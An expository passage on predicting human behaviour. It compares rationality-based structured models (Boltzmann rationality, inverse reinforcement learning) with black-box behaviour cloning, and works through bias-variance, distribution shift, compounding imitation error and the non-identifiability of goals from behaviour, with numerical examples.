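# Predicting human behaviour: rationality assumptions versus models learned from data

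## Two ways to predict what a person will do

Predicting human behaviour means estimating what someone will do next in a given situation, such as what a shopper will buy, whether a patient will take a medicine, or whether a driver will brake. One way is to start from a theory of how people decide, most often the rationality assumption, which holds that people choose actions that at least approximately serve their goals. The data are then needed only to infer those goals. A predictor that takes its form from a theory of decision, with few parameters left to fit, is called a structured model. The other way is to fit a general-purpose learner, such as a neural network, to records of past behaviour without a theory of why people act as they do. This kind of predictor is called a black-box model.

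When a car has to move into the left lane and another driver is coming up slightly behind in that lane, she may brake to let it in or hold her speed. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) built both kinds of predictor for this merge as part of a simulated test of human-robot interaction (HRI).

### Starting from the driver's goals

The structured approach starts with a guess about what drivers care about. Swamy and colleagues wrote the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features: how close the other car is, how near she is to the edge of her lane, how much forward progress she makes, how hard she accelerates or steers, and whether she stays on the road. The modeller chooses the features, then looks for weights under which the recorded driving would have been a good choice. This is inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a reward from behaviour,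 whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. After estimating the weights, the modeller predicts the driver's behaviour by planning the manoeuvre that scores best for her, given where both cars are and what the merging car is about to do.

In this version the modelled driver picks the best manoeuvre exactly. Most work allows for mistakes, and the usual device is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value to the person:

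$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the value of action $a$, the sum runs over all available actions, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. If an action has later consequences, $V$ must include them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives a form it treats as standard, in which $V$ is the total reward from taking the action and behaving optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

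Suppose letting the car in is worth 1 unit more to the driver than holding her speed. The formula then gives a probability of $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)$ that she lets the car in.

| β | Odds in favour of yielding | P(yield) | P(hold speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

At β = 0 she chooses each option with equal probability, and as β grows without limit her choices approach those of a perfect optimiser. The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap in values, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every value. An observer therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a driver is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

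The formula can also be used to infer a person's preferences from her behaviour. Suppose the driver is either patient, so that yielding is worth 1 more to her than holding speed, or hurried, so that it is worth 1 less, and the forecaster starts out undecided. She yields once. With β = 1, Bayes' rule raises the forecaster's belief that she is patient from 0.5 to 0.73. The forecaster is still unsure which type she is, so the predicted probability that she yields at the next merge is an average over both types, 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.61. If she yields again, the prediction rises to 0.68. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) sets out the same two steps for robots, with a belief spread over many possible reward weights instead of two types of driver.

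If the forecaster had assumed β = 3, a single yield would have raised the prediction to 0.91, so the forecast depends heavily on a number that somebody chose. In the lecture slides *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan calls β a "hacky hyperparameter" and proposes inferring it along with the goals. When a person's actions look too poor under the model, the inferred β falls, and the forecasts spread out instead of being confidently wrong.

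The exponential form of the Boltzmann rule can be derived in several ways. The oldest comes from mathematical psychology, where Luce proposed that people pick an option with probability proportional to its desirability; Bobu and colleagues note that the Boltzmann rule follows if desirability is an exponential function of reward. Other derivations start from the person's limits. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the same formula results if people perceive each option's value with a random error that follows a particular skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the rule from satisficing, the habit of settling for good enough. If the forecaster knows only that the person's average reward falls short of the best by some amount ε, the distribution that adds no further assumption is the Boltzmann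 one, and β falls as ε rises. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a derivation by Ortega and Braun in which a person starts out indifferent and has limited energy, measured by β, for finding out which actions are good.

These derivations give the formula a theoretical justification, but they do not show that it describes drivers. All of them imply that errors are random and become rarer the more a driver loses by them.

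### Starting from the record

The black-box approach predicts a driver's actions without modelling what the driver wants. Researchers collect pairs of situations and actions, fit a network that maps situations to actions, and use its output as the prediction. Machine-learning researchers call this behaviour cloning when the aim is to reproduce the person's actions. The network that Swamy and colleagues used has three layers of 128 units. It takes in the recent movements of both cars, their current positions and speeds, and the merging car's plan, and it predicts the driver's next moves. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between those predictions and what drivers did in the recordings.

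Nothing in the network represents a wish to avoid collisions, so if cars rarely cut in close in the recordings, it has little basis for predicting how a driver will react when one does. But it can learn habits that nobody thought to include in a reward. Swamy and colleagues list several ways real drivers might depart from their reward model, including a novice who panics and stops whenever a car comes up close behind. If no setting of the weights reproduces how people behave, the structured model is misspecified, and more data will not fix it. A network can learn that panicking novices stop if it has enough recordings of them.

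A single network fitted to everybody would not distinguish patient drivers from hurried ones. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by training a network on many different simulated agents in small grid worlds. One part of the network condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, its "character", and another part uses that list to predict the agent's next action. The paper contrasts this with what it describes as hand-crafted models of noisily rational planners. The network also has a prior about new agents, but it learns that prior from the agents in its training set, so the prior suits agents of that kind.

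### Every learner leans somewhere

A learner with no preference among possible rules could not predict what a person will do in a situation it hasn't observed. Suppose three yes-or-no facts describe a merge: whether traffic is heavy, whether it is raining, and whether the merging car signals. That gives 8 possible situations and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for when a driver yields. Observing the driver once in each of five situations leaves 8 rules that fit the record. In any of the three unseen situations, she yields under 4 of those rules and holds her speed under the other 4, so the data don't favour either prediction.

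Mitchell defined a bias in 1980 as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another apart from consistency with the observed cases, as quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey of the subject. This is now called inductive bias. A neural network gets its inductive bias from its architecture and training procedure, and in practice tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The rationality assumption is a much more specific bias. It is a structured prior, meaning a bias that comes from a theory of how people decide and is imposed either as a fixed form or as a starting point that data can override.

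Dragan's slides illustrate this with a large region containing every possible rule for turning situations into actions and, inside it, a smaller region containing the rules that humans follow. The designer has to decide which part of the large region to search. Searching a small part needs little data but may miss the rules that humans follow. Assuming perfect optimisation makes the search region about as small as it can be, assuming Boltzmann rationality enlarges it by one parameter, and using a large network extends it to nearly every possible rule.

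Many models fall between these two approaches. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents a series of models of an agent walking through a maze. In the simplest, the agent has one fixed goal, so only a low β can explain a detour. A second model adds a probability that the agent changes its goal after each step, and a third allows an intermediate stop. Each addition lets the model fit paths that the simplest one has to treat as noise. Dragan instead relaxes the assumption that the person's beliefs are correct. Someone may steer sensibly given a wrong idea of how the vehicle responds, and the modeller can infer that idea along with the goal.

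Bounded-rationality theories also model systematic mistakes, such as loss aversion or sensitivity to a question's wording. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that random noise around the optimum cannot capture such mistakes. Prospect theory builds these biases into the value function, while resource-rational theories try to derive them from the limits on a person's time and computing power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the resource-rational approach as an inductive bias, because a hand-made list of known biases will omit those psychologists have not yet discovered. Hybrid models, at the flexible end of this middle ground, combine a structured prior with a flexible learner. Swamy and colleagues hoped for hybrids that would rely on the theory when data are scarce and on the flexible learner once there are enough.

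### When circumstances change, and when people do

A bias matters most where there is little data, and the data can fall short in two different ways. In covariate shift, the mix of situations changes while people's responses to each situation stay the same. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella whenever it rains moves from Madrid to Bergen, where it rains more often, and now carries it most mornings. In model shift, a person's response to the same situation changes, as when she buys a good raincoat and starts leaving the umbrella at home in the same rain. With $x$ for the situation and $a$ for the action, covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not $P(a \mid x)$, while model shift changes $P(a \mid x)$.

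The merging driver shows why a structured model might cope better with covariate shift. If a lorry is close behind her, in a place where no lorry appeared in the recordings, braking brings her nearer to another vehicle. The modeller already has a weight for nearness, so the planner can recompute her best manoeuvre, but only if the modeller counted vehicles behind as well as in front. The network has to extrapolate from cases without a lorry.

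A robot car can also cause covariate shift itself by acting on its predictions. Swamy and colleagues point out that the car will make moves that other drivers never faced in the training data, and that an error rate of ε on the original data can grow to an error of order εT² over T steps.

Model shift is harder than covariate shift for both approaches. If the driver is late for a flight today, the weights estimated last month are as outdated as the network trained last month, although there are fewer weights to re-estimate. Whether a change counts as model shift or covariate shift also depends on what the modeller records. If the modeller adds "owns a raincoat" to the description of the situation, the woman's change of habit becomes a covariate shift.

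### Keeping score

In an online experiment by Bobu and colleagues, participants chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 people saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, nearly identical to the one already there, and 41% went left. The Boltzmann rule treats the three right-hand routes as separate options and predicts that 23% would go left. LESS, the alternative proposed by Bobu and colleagues, gives less weight to similar routes and predicts 47.5%. The scores below can be calculated by hand from these percentages.

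| | Boltzmann | LESS | A forecaster who knew the true share was 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share going left | 0.23 | 0.475 | 0.41 |
| Squared error on the share | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Squared error on single choices | 0.274 | 0.246 | 0.242 |
| Log-likelihood per choice | −0.757 | −0.685 | −0.677 |

Squared error is the squared difference between the prediction and what happened. It can fall to zero when the prediction is compared with the group's share, but not when it is compared with single choices, because each person goes either left or right and a forecast of 0.41 always misses by something. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what the person did, averaged over choices. Values nearer zero are better, and confident forecasts that turn out wrong lower the score sharply. A practical reason for including β is that a model of a perfect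 optimiser gives probability zero to any mistake, so it scores minus infinity the first time someone makes one.

The right-hand column is the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the randomness in people's responses. A perfect model of this group, asked to name each person's route, would predict "right" every time and be correct for 59% of them. Raw accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ceiling. Rabinowitz and colleagues measure the gap directly with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is 0.080 for Boltzmann and 0.009 for LESS. The ceiling is itself an estimate. With 37 people, the share of 41% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and LESS's prediction falls well within that margin while Boltzmann's falls outside it. The ceiling also rises if the forecaster is allowed to know more about each person, because some of the apparent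 randomness in a group comes from stable differences between its members.

### Where the rationality assumption came from

Economists made the assumption into a general method of prediction. In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, Becker (1976) combined maximising behaviour, market equilibrium and stable preferences, and applied them to marriage, crime and family size as well as to market prices. The preferences he held fixed were for underlying things such as health or prestige, not particular goods. If these preferences are stable, a change in behaviour must come from a change in prices, income or information, all of which an analyst can try to measure. The analyst also may not explain away a failed prediction by saying that tastes have changed. In the terms used above, Becker assumed that most apparent model shift is covariate shift in a variable missing from the model.

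Critics can object that Becker's method could explain any behaviour. When people pass up a profitable opportunity, he postulates hidden costs, and he concedes that this completes the system in an almost tautological way. He replies that the system still makes predictions that could fail, such as that people have fewer children when children become more expensive. This defence supports maximisation less than it seems to, because Becker also notes that demand can fall as price rises even if nobody maximises anything.

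Psychologists arrived at the rationality assumption as a theory of how people understand each other. Infants of six to twelve months already expect a moving figure to take an efficient path to its goal. Baker and colleagues modelled that expectation with the Bayesian calculation described earlier, which infers the goal from the path and then predicts the next step by averaging over the goals that remain plausible. In the first of their 2009 experiments, 16 participants watched animated "aliens" move through mazes and rated which of three goals each was heading for. The model that allowed goals to change matched their ratings best. This is good evidence that people expect roughly rational behaviour from others, but it doesn't show that people behave that way. The task was also very different from predicting what drivers will do on a motorway.

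Assuming that people act rationally appealed to roboticists because it reduces the data they need. Earlier programs for recognising plans needed either someone to specify how people act on each goal or a large dataset from which to estimate it. Baker and colleagues argued that a principle of rational action generates predictions for new situations without that dataset, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already applied it to cases where the obstacles move. In a set of slides, Dragan asks which inductive bias suits human-robot interaction and answers that humans have intent, so a robot should learn only the parameters of the person's utility rather than the whole mapping from situations to actions. Needing less data is particularly useful for robots, because collecting data on their own mistakes means making those mistakes around people.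 Swamy and colleagues wrote that even if humans do read each other this way, it is not at all clear that robots should. They expected black-box models to outperform models that assume rationality in most settings once enough of the right data had been collected.

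## What statistical theory says about data, error and new situations

Textbook statistics gives a rough estimate of how much data a black-box model needs before it outperforms one that assumes rationality. The estimate depends heavily on how wrong that assumption is. Determining the right kind of data is harder, because a model's error also depends on where the recordings came from and whether its own predictions feed into later ones.

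### Bias, variance and the crossover point

A forecaster might want to predict how hard a driver brakes when another car merges. The driver's braking follows a regular pattern but varies around it from one occasion to the next, with variance $s^2$. This variation sets the noise ceiling. A model's additional error, called the excess error, is the average squared gap between its predictions and the driver's regular pattern.

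A model's excess error is the sum of its squared bias and its variance. Bias is the gap that would remain even with unlimited data because the model is misspecified. Variance is the error that comes from estimating the model's parameters on a limited sample, since a different sample would have produced different estimates. Making a model more flexible usually lowers its bias and raises its variance, which statisticians call the bias-variance trade-off.

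In a linear model the variance depends on a simple count. The noise in $n$ recordings has a total squared size of about $ns^2$. A least-squares fit with $p$ free parameters can follow the noise in $p$ of its $n$ independent directions, so it absorbs about $ps^2$ of the total, or $s^2p/n$ per recording. Now compare a structured model that has $k$ parameters and squared bias $b^2$ with a flexible one that has $K$ parameters and no bias:

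$$E_{\text{structured}} \approx b^2 + \frac{s^2k}{n}, \qquad E_{\text{flexible}} \approx \frac{s^2K}{n}$$

The two are equal at the crossover point,

$$n^* = \frac{s^2(K-k)}{b^2}$$

With $s^2 = 1$, $k = 2$, $K = 200$ and $b^2 = 0.01$, the crossover comes at 198/0.01 = 19,800 recordings.

| Recordings | Excess error, structured | Excess error, flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0140 | 0.4000 |
| 5,000 | 0.0104 | 0.0400 |
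| 19,800 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |

Because the bias is squared, the flexible model overtakes a theory that is twice as wrong with a quarter as many recordings, at 4,950. Choosing the wrong model adds far more error when recordings are few. Using the flexible model at 500 recordings adds 0.386 to the squared error, while using the structured model at 100,000 adds 0.008, which is under 1% of the noise variance.

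The approximation's largest omission is regularisation, which is any penalty or training practice that keeps a flexible model from fitting noise. If a penalty makes the 200-parameter model behave as though it had 50, the crossover falls to 4,800. But the penalty also introduces some bias, say $c^2$, and the denominator becomes $b^2 - c^2$. With $c^2 = 0.002$, the crossover rises to 6,000, and if the flexible model's bias is as large as the theory's, there is no crossover.

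The parameter count is also a poor guide for neural networks. Many have more parameters than there are recordings, and some of these still predict well because of the inductive bias that training gives them. In linear models, the formula underestimates the flexible model's variance when $n$ is only a little above $K$. With normally distributed inputs, the exact variance is $s^2K/(n-K-1)$, which at 250 recordings is about 4.1 instead of 0.8. The formula also assumes independent recordings, but a forecaster learns much less about drivers in general from a thousand merges by one driver than from one merge each by a thousand drivers. The crossovers that researchers have measured on large choice datasets may therefore be far from those the formula predicts.

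### Hard restrictions and soft priors

The structured model in that calculation stays biased however many recordings it is fitted to, because its form is a hard restriction that excludes the true pattern. A forecaster can also use a theory as a soft prior, a starting point that recordings gradually override.

The simplest case is a single number, such as the driver's average braking in one kind of merge. A theory supplies a guess that is off by $d$. The forecaster counts the guess as if it were worth $m$ recordings and averages it with the $n$ real ones:

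$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n \times \text{sample mean} + m \times \text{guess}}{n+m}$$

The guess pulls the estimate away from the truth by $md/(n+m)$, and the noise contributes a variance of $ns^2/(n+m)^2$. The mean squared error is therefore

$$\frac{m^2d^2 + ns^2}{(n+m)^2}$$

The plain sample mean has an error of $s^2/n$. Setting the prior's error below that and cancelling terms gives the condition under which the prior helps:

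$$d^2 < s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{2}{m}\right)$$

With $s^2 = 1$, $m = 20$ and $n = 10$, the limit on $d^2$ is 0.2, so the guess may be off by up to about 0.45. For comparison, the table also includes a hard restriction, in which the forecaster uses the guess and ignores the recordings.

| Recordings | Guess off by | Sample mean | Soft prior | Hard restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
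| 10 | 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.171 | 0.360 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.360 |

A bad soft prior adds substantial error at ten recordings and almost none at a thousand. The $2/m$ in the condition does not shrink with more recordings, so a guess that is off by less than about 0.32 helps at every sample size, though only slightly when there are many recordings. A guess that is off by 0.6 helps for the first three recordings and hurts from the fourth. The best weight is $m = s^2/d^2$, which is 25 for the better guess and about 3 for the worse one. A forecaster doesn't know $d$ in advance but can estimate it from the theory's errors for other drivers.

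A prior can be soft about a model's parameters and still fix the model's form. The Boltzmann forecaster who spreads belief over many possible reward weights has a soft prior about the weights but a hard restriction to the Boltzmann formula. If no weights make stopping dead a good manoeuvre, no number of recordings will lead that forecaster to expect the panicking novice to do it. To soften the restriction, the modeller has to allow for behaviour outside the theory, for example by training a network first on the theory's predictions and then on real recordings.

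### Wrong models in new situations

The bias $b^2$ depends on which situations the sample contains as well as on the model. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) develop this point in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, building on work by the econometrician Halbert White in the early 1980s. If the true relation is curved and the analyst fits a straight line, the slope of the best line depends on where the inputs lie.

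If $y = x^2$, the best-fitting line depends on the range of $x$, even with no noise and unlimited data. When $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is $y = x - 1/6$. When $x$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is $y = 3x - 13/6$, which is three times as steep. This is pure covariate shift, because only the distribution of $x$ has changed, yet the parameters fitted to the first range are wrong for the second.

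Buja and colleagues describe how curvature adds variance as well as bias. Even without noise, a straight line fitted to a curve changes slightly from one finite sample of inputs to the next. In data on homelessness across 505 Los Angeles census tracts, they compared the usual standard errors with robust ones, which allow for a wrong model. The robust standard error was 1.8 times the usual one for the share of industrial property and about 0.6 times for median income. The variance term $s^2k/n$ assumes that the model's form is right, so it can be too small or too large.

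*Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a model as misspecified if its best-fitting parameters change with the mix of situations. A modeller can check for this by estimating a driver's reward weights once from quiet roads and once from busy ones. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error, either the reward model is wrong or the driver wants different things in traffic. If they don't, the model could still be misspecified, because the check covers only the roads in the sample.

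Extrapolation makes the problem much larger. Suppose the recordings cover 0 to 1, the true relationship is $y = x^2$, and the forecaster needs a prediction at $x = 2$, where the true value is 4. The line predicts 1.83, and a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer from the most similar recorded case, predicts about 1. Both are badly off, but the line is closer, despite being the wrong model, because it keeps rising as the real curve does. Its squared bias averages 0.0056 over the recorded range but reaches 4.7 at $x = 2$, so a crossover point calculated from the recorded range would not apply there.

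Now suppose that $y = x$ up to $x = 1$ and $y$ stays at 1 after that. Many responses level off like this. For example, a driver brakes harder as the gap closes until the pedal reaches the floor. The line fits every recording exactly but predicts 2 at $x = 2$, while the nearest-neighbour rule correctly predicts 1.

A forecaster cannot tell from the fit to old situations which example resembles the problem at hand, since the line fits the recordings perfectly in the example where it hurts and worse in the one where it helps. The answer depends on whether the assumed structure continues beyond the data, which the forecaster has to learn from another source. The rationality assumption is a claim about what continues, namely that people carry their goals into situations nobody has recorded. It seems to have some value for predicting choices between gambles. *The Transfer Performance of Economic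 Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that black boxes transferred worse than economic models mainly when the gambles changed, rather than when people's responses to them changed.

If the new situations overlap with the old ones, the modeller can adjust for the difference by weighting the data. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed weighting each recording by the ratio of how common its situation is in the new setting to how common it is in the old. In large samples, the unweighted fit is best if the model is correct, and weighting by the full ratio is best if it is wrong. When the model is wrong and the sample is moderate, a weighting between those two is best.

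The curve $y = x^2$, now with noise of variance 1, shows why. Suppose the recordings cover 0 to 1 evenly, but the new situations all lie between 0.5 and 1. Full weighting discards the lower half of the data and fits a steeper line to the rest. On the new range, this cuts the squared bias sixteenfold, from 0.0056 to 0.0003. It also doubles the variance of the fitted line, from $2/n$ to $4/n$, so weighting reduces the total error only with more than 384 recordings. Weighting cannot help at $x = 2$, because there are no recordings there to weight.

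### Why errors can compound

A driver's next ten seconds are harder to predict than her next tenth of a second. To predict further ahead, a cloned policy has to take its own predicted position as the next input. If that position is slightly wrong, it makes its next prediction from a situation the driver was never in. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives the quadratic growth in error mentioned earlier.

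Suppose the cloned policy errs with probability ε per step, measured on situations visited by the person it imitates, whom the literature calls the expert. In the worst case, one mistake takes the policy into a situation the recordings never covered, and it errs at every step from then on. A first mistake at step $t$ happens with probability of about ε and leads to errors on the remaining $T - t$ steps. Summing over all $t$ gives about $εT^2/2$ mistakes, which is within the upper bound of $εT^2$ that Ross and Bagnell proved. The table uses ε = 0.001.

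| Steps | Expected mistakes if it recovers at once | If it never recovers | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Quadratic growth thus requires several conditions to hold together. The policy's outputs must affect its later inputs, which rules out a forecaster who predicts one step at a time and then observes the outcome. A mistake must lead to unfamiliar situations, and the policy must do badly in them. The mistakes must also be hard to undo. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express this last condition with a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy has error rate $ε$ on the situations it visits itself, its total loss exceeds the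 expert's by at most $uTε$. When the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the growth is linear. When a single mistake affects all the remaining steps, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. The learner first trains on recordings of the expert. It then acts for itself while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken, and it retrains on all the data so far. Repeating this adds many situations that follow the learner's own mistakes to the dataset. They report that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

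This is awkward to do with a driver on a real road, because she cannot pause to label situations she is not in. The nearest equivalent in the work of Swamy and colleagues is to let the robot car drive using its current model of her, record how she reacts, and refit the model.

### What recent theory has revised

For over a decade the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is often too pessimistic. They assume that one of the candidate rules matches the expert exactly, that her behaviour has no randomness, and that the learner picks the rule with the best log-likelihood. With probability $1-δ$, the loss over a whole journey is then at most

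$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/δ)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a journey can offer, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate rules and $n$ is the number of recorded journeys. With a million candidate rules, 5,000 journeys and 95% confidence, that comes to 2.8% of $R$. The number of steps does not appear.

Journey length drops out because Foster and colleagues count journeys instead of steps. A clone loses at most $R$ on a journey where it ever departs from the expert, and nothing on the others. A rule that departs from the expert somewhere in 1% of journeys has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of matching all of 500 recorded journeys, whether they last ten steps or a thousand. Mistakes spread over many journeys therefore soon show up in the recordings, while mistakes bunched into a few journeys can ruin only those few. The older argument combined the worst case for how often a clone errs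 with the worst case for how much damage follows, and the two cannot occur together under these assumptions. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct for a given ε.

The loss depends on the number of steps again if the assumptions change. If every step can add its own reward, $R$ and the loss both grow with the length of the journey, though the loss grows only linearly. If the learner fits a separate rule for every step instead of one for the whole journey, the growth is quadratic again. In the experiments by Foster and colleagues, the clone's loss as a share of the possible reward did not rise with the number of steps in a simulated walking task, and it fell slightly in an Atari game. The expert in both experiments was a trained program rather than a person.

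People also behave with some randomness, which makes the theoretical results less favourable. With a random expert and rewards at every step, the number of recordings needed for a given total loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even one that can query the expert. This bound concerns reward, but a forecaster usually wants the right probabilities for what the driver will do. Foster and colleagues also bound the error in those probabilities, measured as the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and true distributions of whole journeys. The horizon does not appear in this second bound, even when the expert is random.

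The assumption that some candidate rule matches the expert is the one most likely to fail for human behaviour. A large network can represent almost any function of its inputs, but if the driver heard a horn and the recordings contain no sound, no setting of the network reproduces her behaviour. The black-box model is then misspecified too. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases where the best available model is within a squared distance of ε² of the expert over the whole sequence, but log-likelihood training picks one whose squared distance is on the order of ε² times the number of steps. No objective that adds up a loss per step can avoid that growth in general. Another estimator avoids it but is impractical to compute, and for one simple class of models the paper proves, under a standard cryptographic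 assumption, that no efficient algorithm does much better.

A comparison of two sets of experiments also suggests that misspecification is a more important cause of compounding error than a shortage of data. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that, with a misspecified learner, error grew strongly with the horizon under cloning and less strongly under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks with a well-specified learner.

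Continuous actions are a separate problem, because a theory that counts any difference from the expert as an error gives no guarantee for them. A model trained to imitate a driver can choose to yield exactly when she would, but it will never match her steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step is over 100 times larger after 50 steps.

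In their proof, Simchowitz and colleagues describe two possible worlds that a learner cannot distinguish using the expert's recordings. The expert's corrections in each world would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates them well will go wrong in one. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control at all gave larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller ones later. These cases were specially constructed, and the problem did not appear in Foster and colleagues' walking task, which also had continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works if the expert's recordings are varied enough, and in their simulations, committing to several actions at a time helped.

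This result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, even though that method assumes goals, if it learns from recordings alone and outputs a policy of the same simple kind. The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions. The structured model of a merging driver usually has that knowledge built in, because its planner includes equations for how cars move. Some of the model's advantage over long horizons may therefore come from the physics rather than from the assumption that the driver is rational.

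*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who follows a good rule but slips with probability η at each step, and a learner that aims to do as well as the rule without the slips. If the learner has only recordings, the number of journeys it needs can grow exponentially with their length, even if it knows how often slips occur and what they look like. With η = 0.05 and 100 steps, only about one journey in 170 contains no slip. If the learner can choose situations and ask the noisy expert what she would do in them, the requirement grows only polynomially. The exponential growth is a problem for a forecaster who wants to work out from recordings what a driver was trying to do, but not for one who wants to predict her actual behaviour, slips included.

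## Whether goals can be told apart from mistakes

A structured model divides a driver's behaviour into a goal, such as getting home quickly without a collision, and a planner, which turns a goal and a situation into an action. The planner includes the driver's skill, habits and biases. The model can predict behaviour on an unfamiliar road because the modeller can apply the same goal and planner there. But recordings contain only actions, and many combinations of goal and planner produce the same actions.

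### One record, several explanations

Suppose a person chooses between A and B many times and picks A 80% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, A is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than B. But the choices fit equally well with β = −1, which describes someone who tends to pick the option she values less, if B is worth 1.39 more than A. She might also value the two equally and pick A out of habit.

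| Explanation | Value of A minus value of B | P(A) on the record | P(A) with mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pursuer, β = 1 | +1.39 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Noisy avoider, β = −1 | −1.39 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Habit | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80, since no choice was a mistake |

More choices of this kind won't distinguish someone who pursues what they value from someone who avoids it, because reversing the signs of both β and the difference in value leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. The same is true with twenty options if the forecaster reverses the signs of β and every value.

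*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves in general that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner is allowed to ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so the problem is not a shortage of data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports from earlier work that watching the person in several environments can narrow down the reward when the observer knows the planner. More environments may not help when the planner is also unknown.

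An appendix to the 2017 paper gives a more natural example. Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, and Bob, who has been playing confidently, can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, given the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that his hand is stronger. These goals are opposites, yet the call fits both. If Bob showed her a weak hand, a money-seeker would call and a flatterer would fold, so an observer could then infer her goal, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she sees. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot come from observation alone.

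### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

Scientists normally prefer the simplest of many explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a goal-and-planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Adding one short instruction, to run the planner on the goal, turns any such program into one that generates the behaviour. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

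Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum because each needs only the program for the behaviour and a few extra lines. One combines a goal of zero with a planner that ignores goals. Another describes a perfect optimiser who receives a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does. A third describes a perfect anti-optimiser who receives −1 for the same actions.

A sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how large each bias is. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such details, and the judgement of what counts as a bias, add information that the behaviour does not contain. As evidence, they point out that people disagree about what is rational and even change their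 own minds about it. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the results cover only languages in which operations such as negation are short.

The conjecture matters less for the noisy avoider, because reversing the signs of both the goal and the planner adds only a few instructions to the program, however long it is. Preferring simpler programs therefore does not distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite.

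None of this makes behaviour harder to predict. If the shortest program that reproduces a driver's behaviour works by planning routes home, the absurd pairs also contain that program, labelled differently.

### When a forecaster needs the right answer

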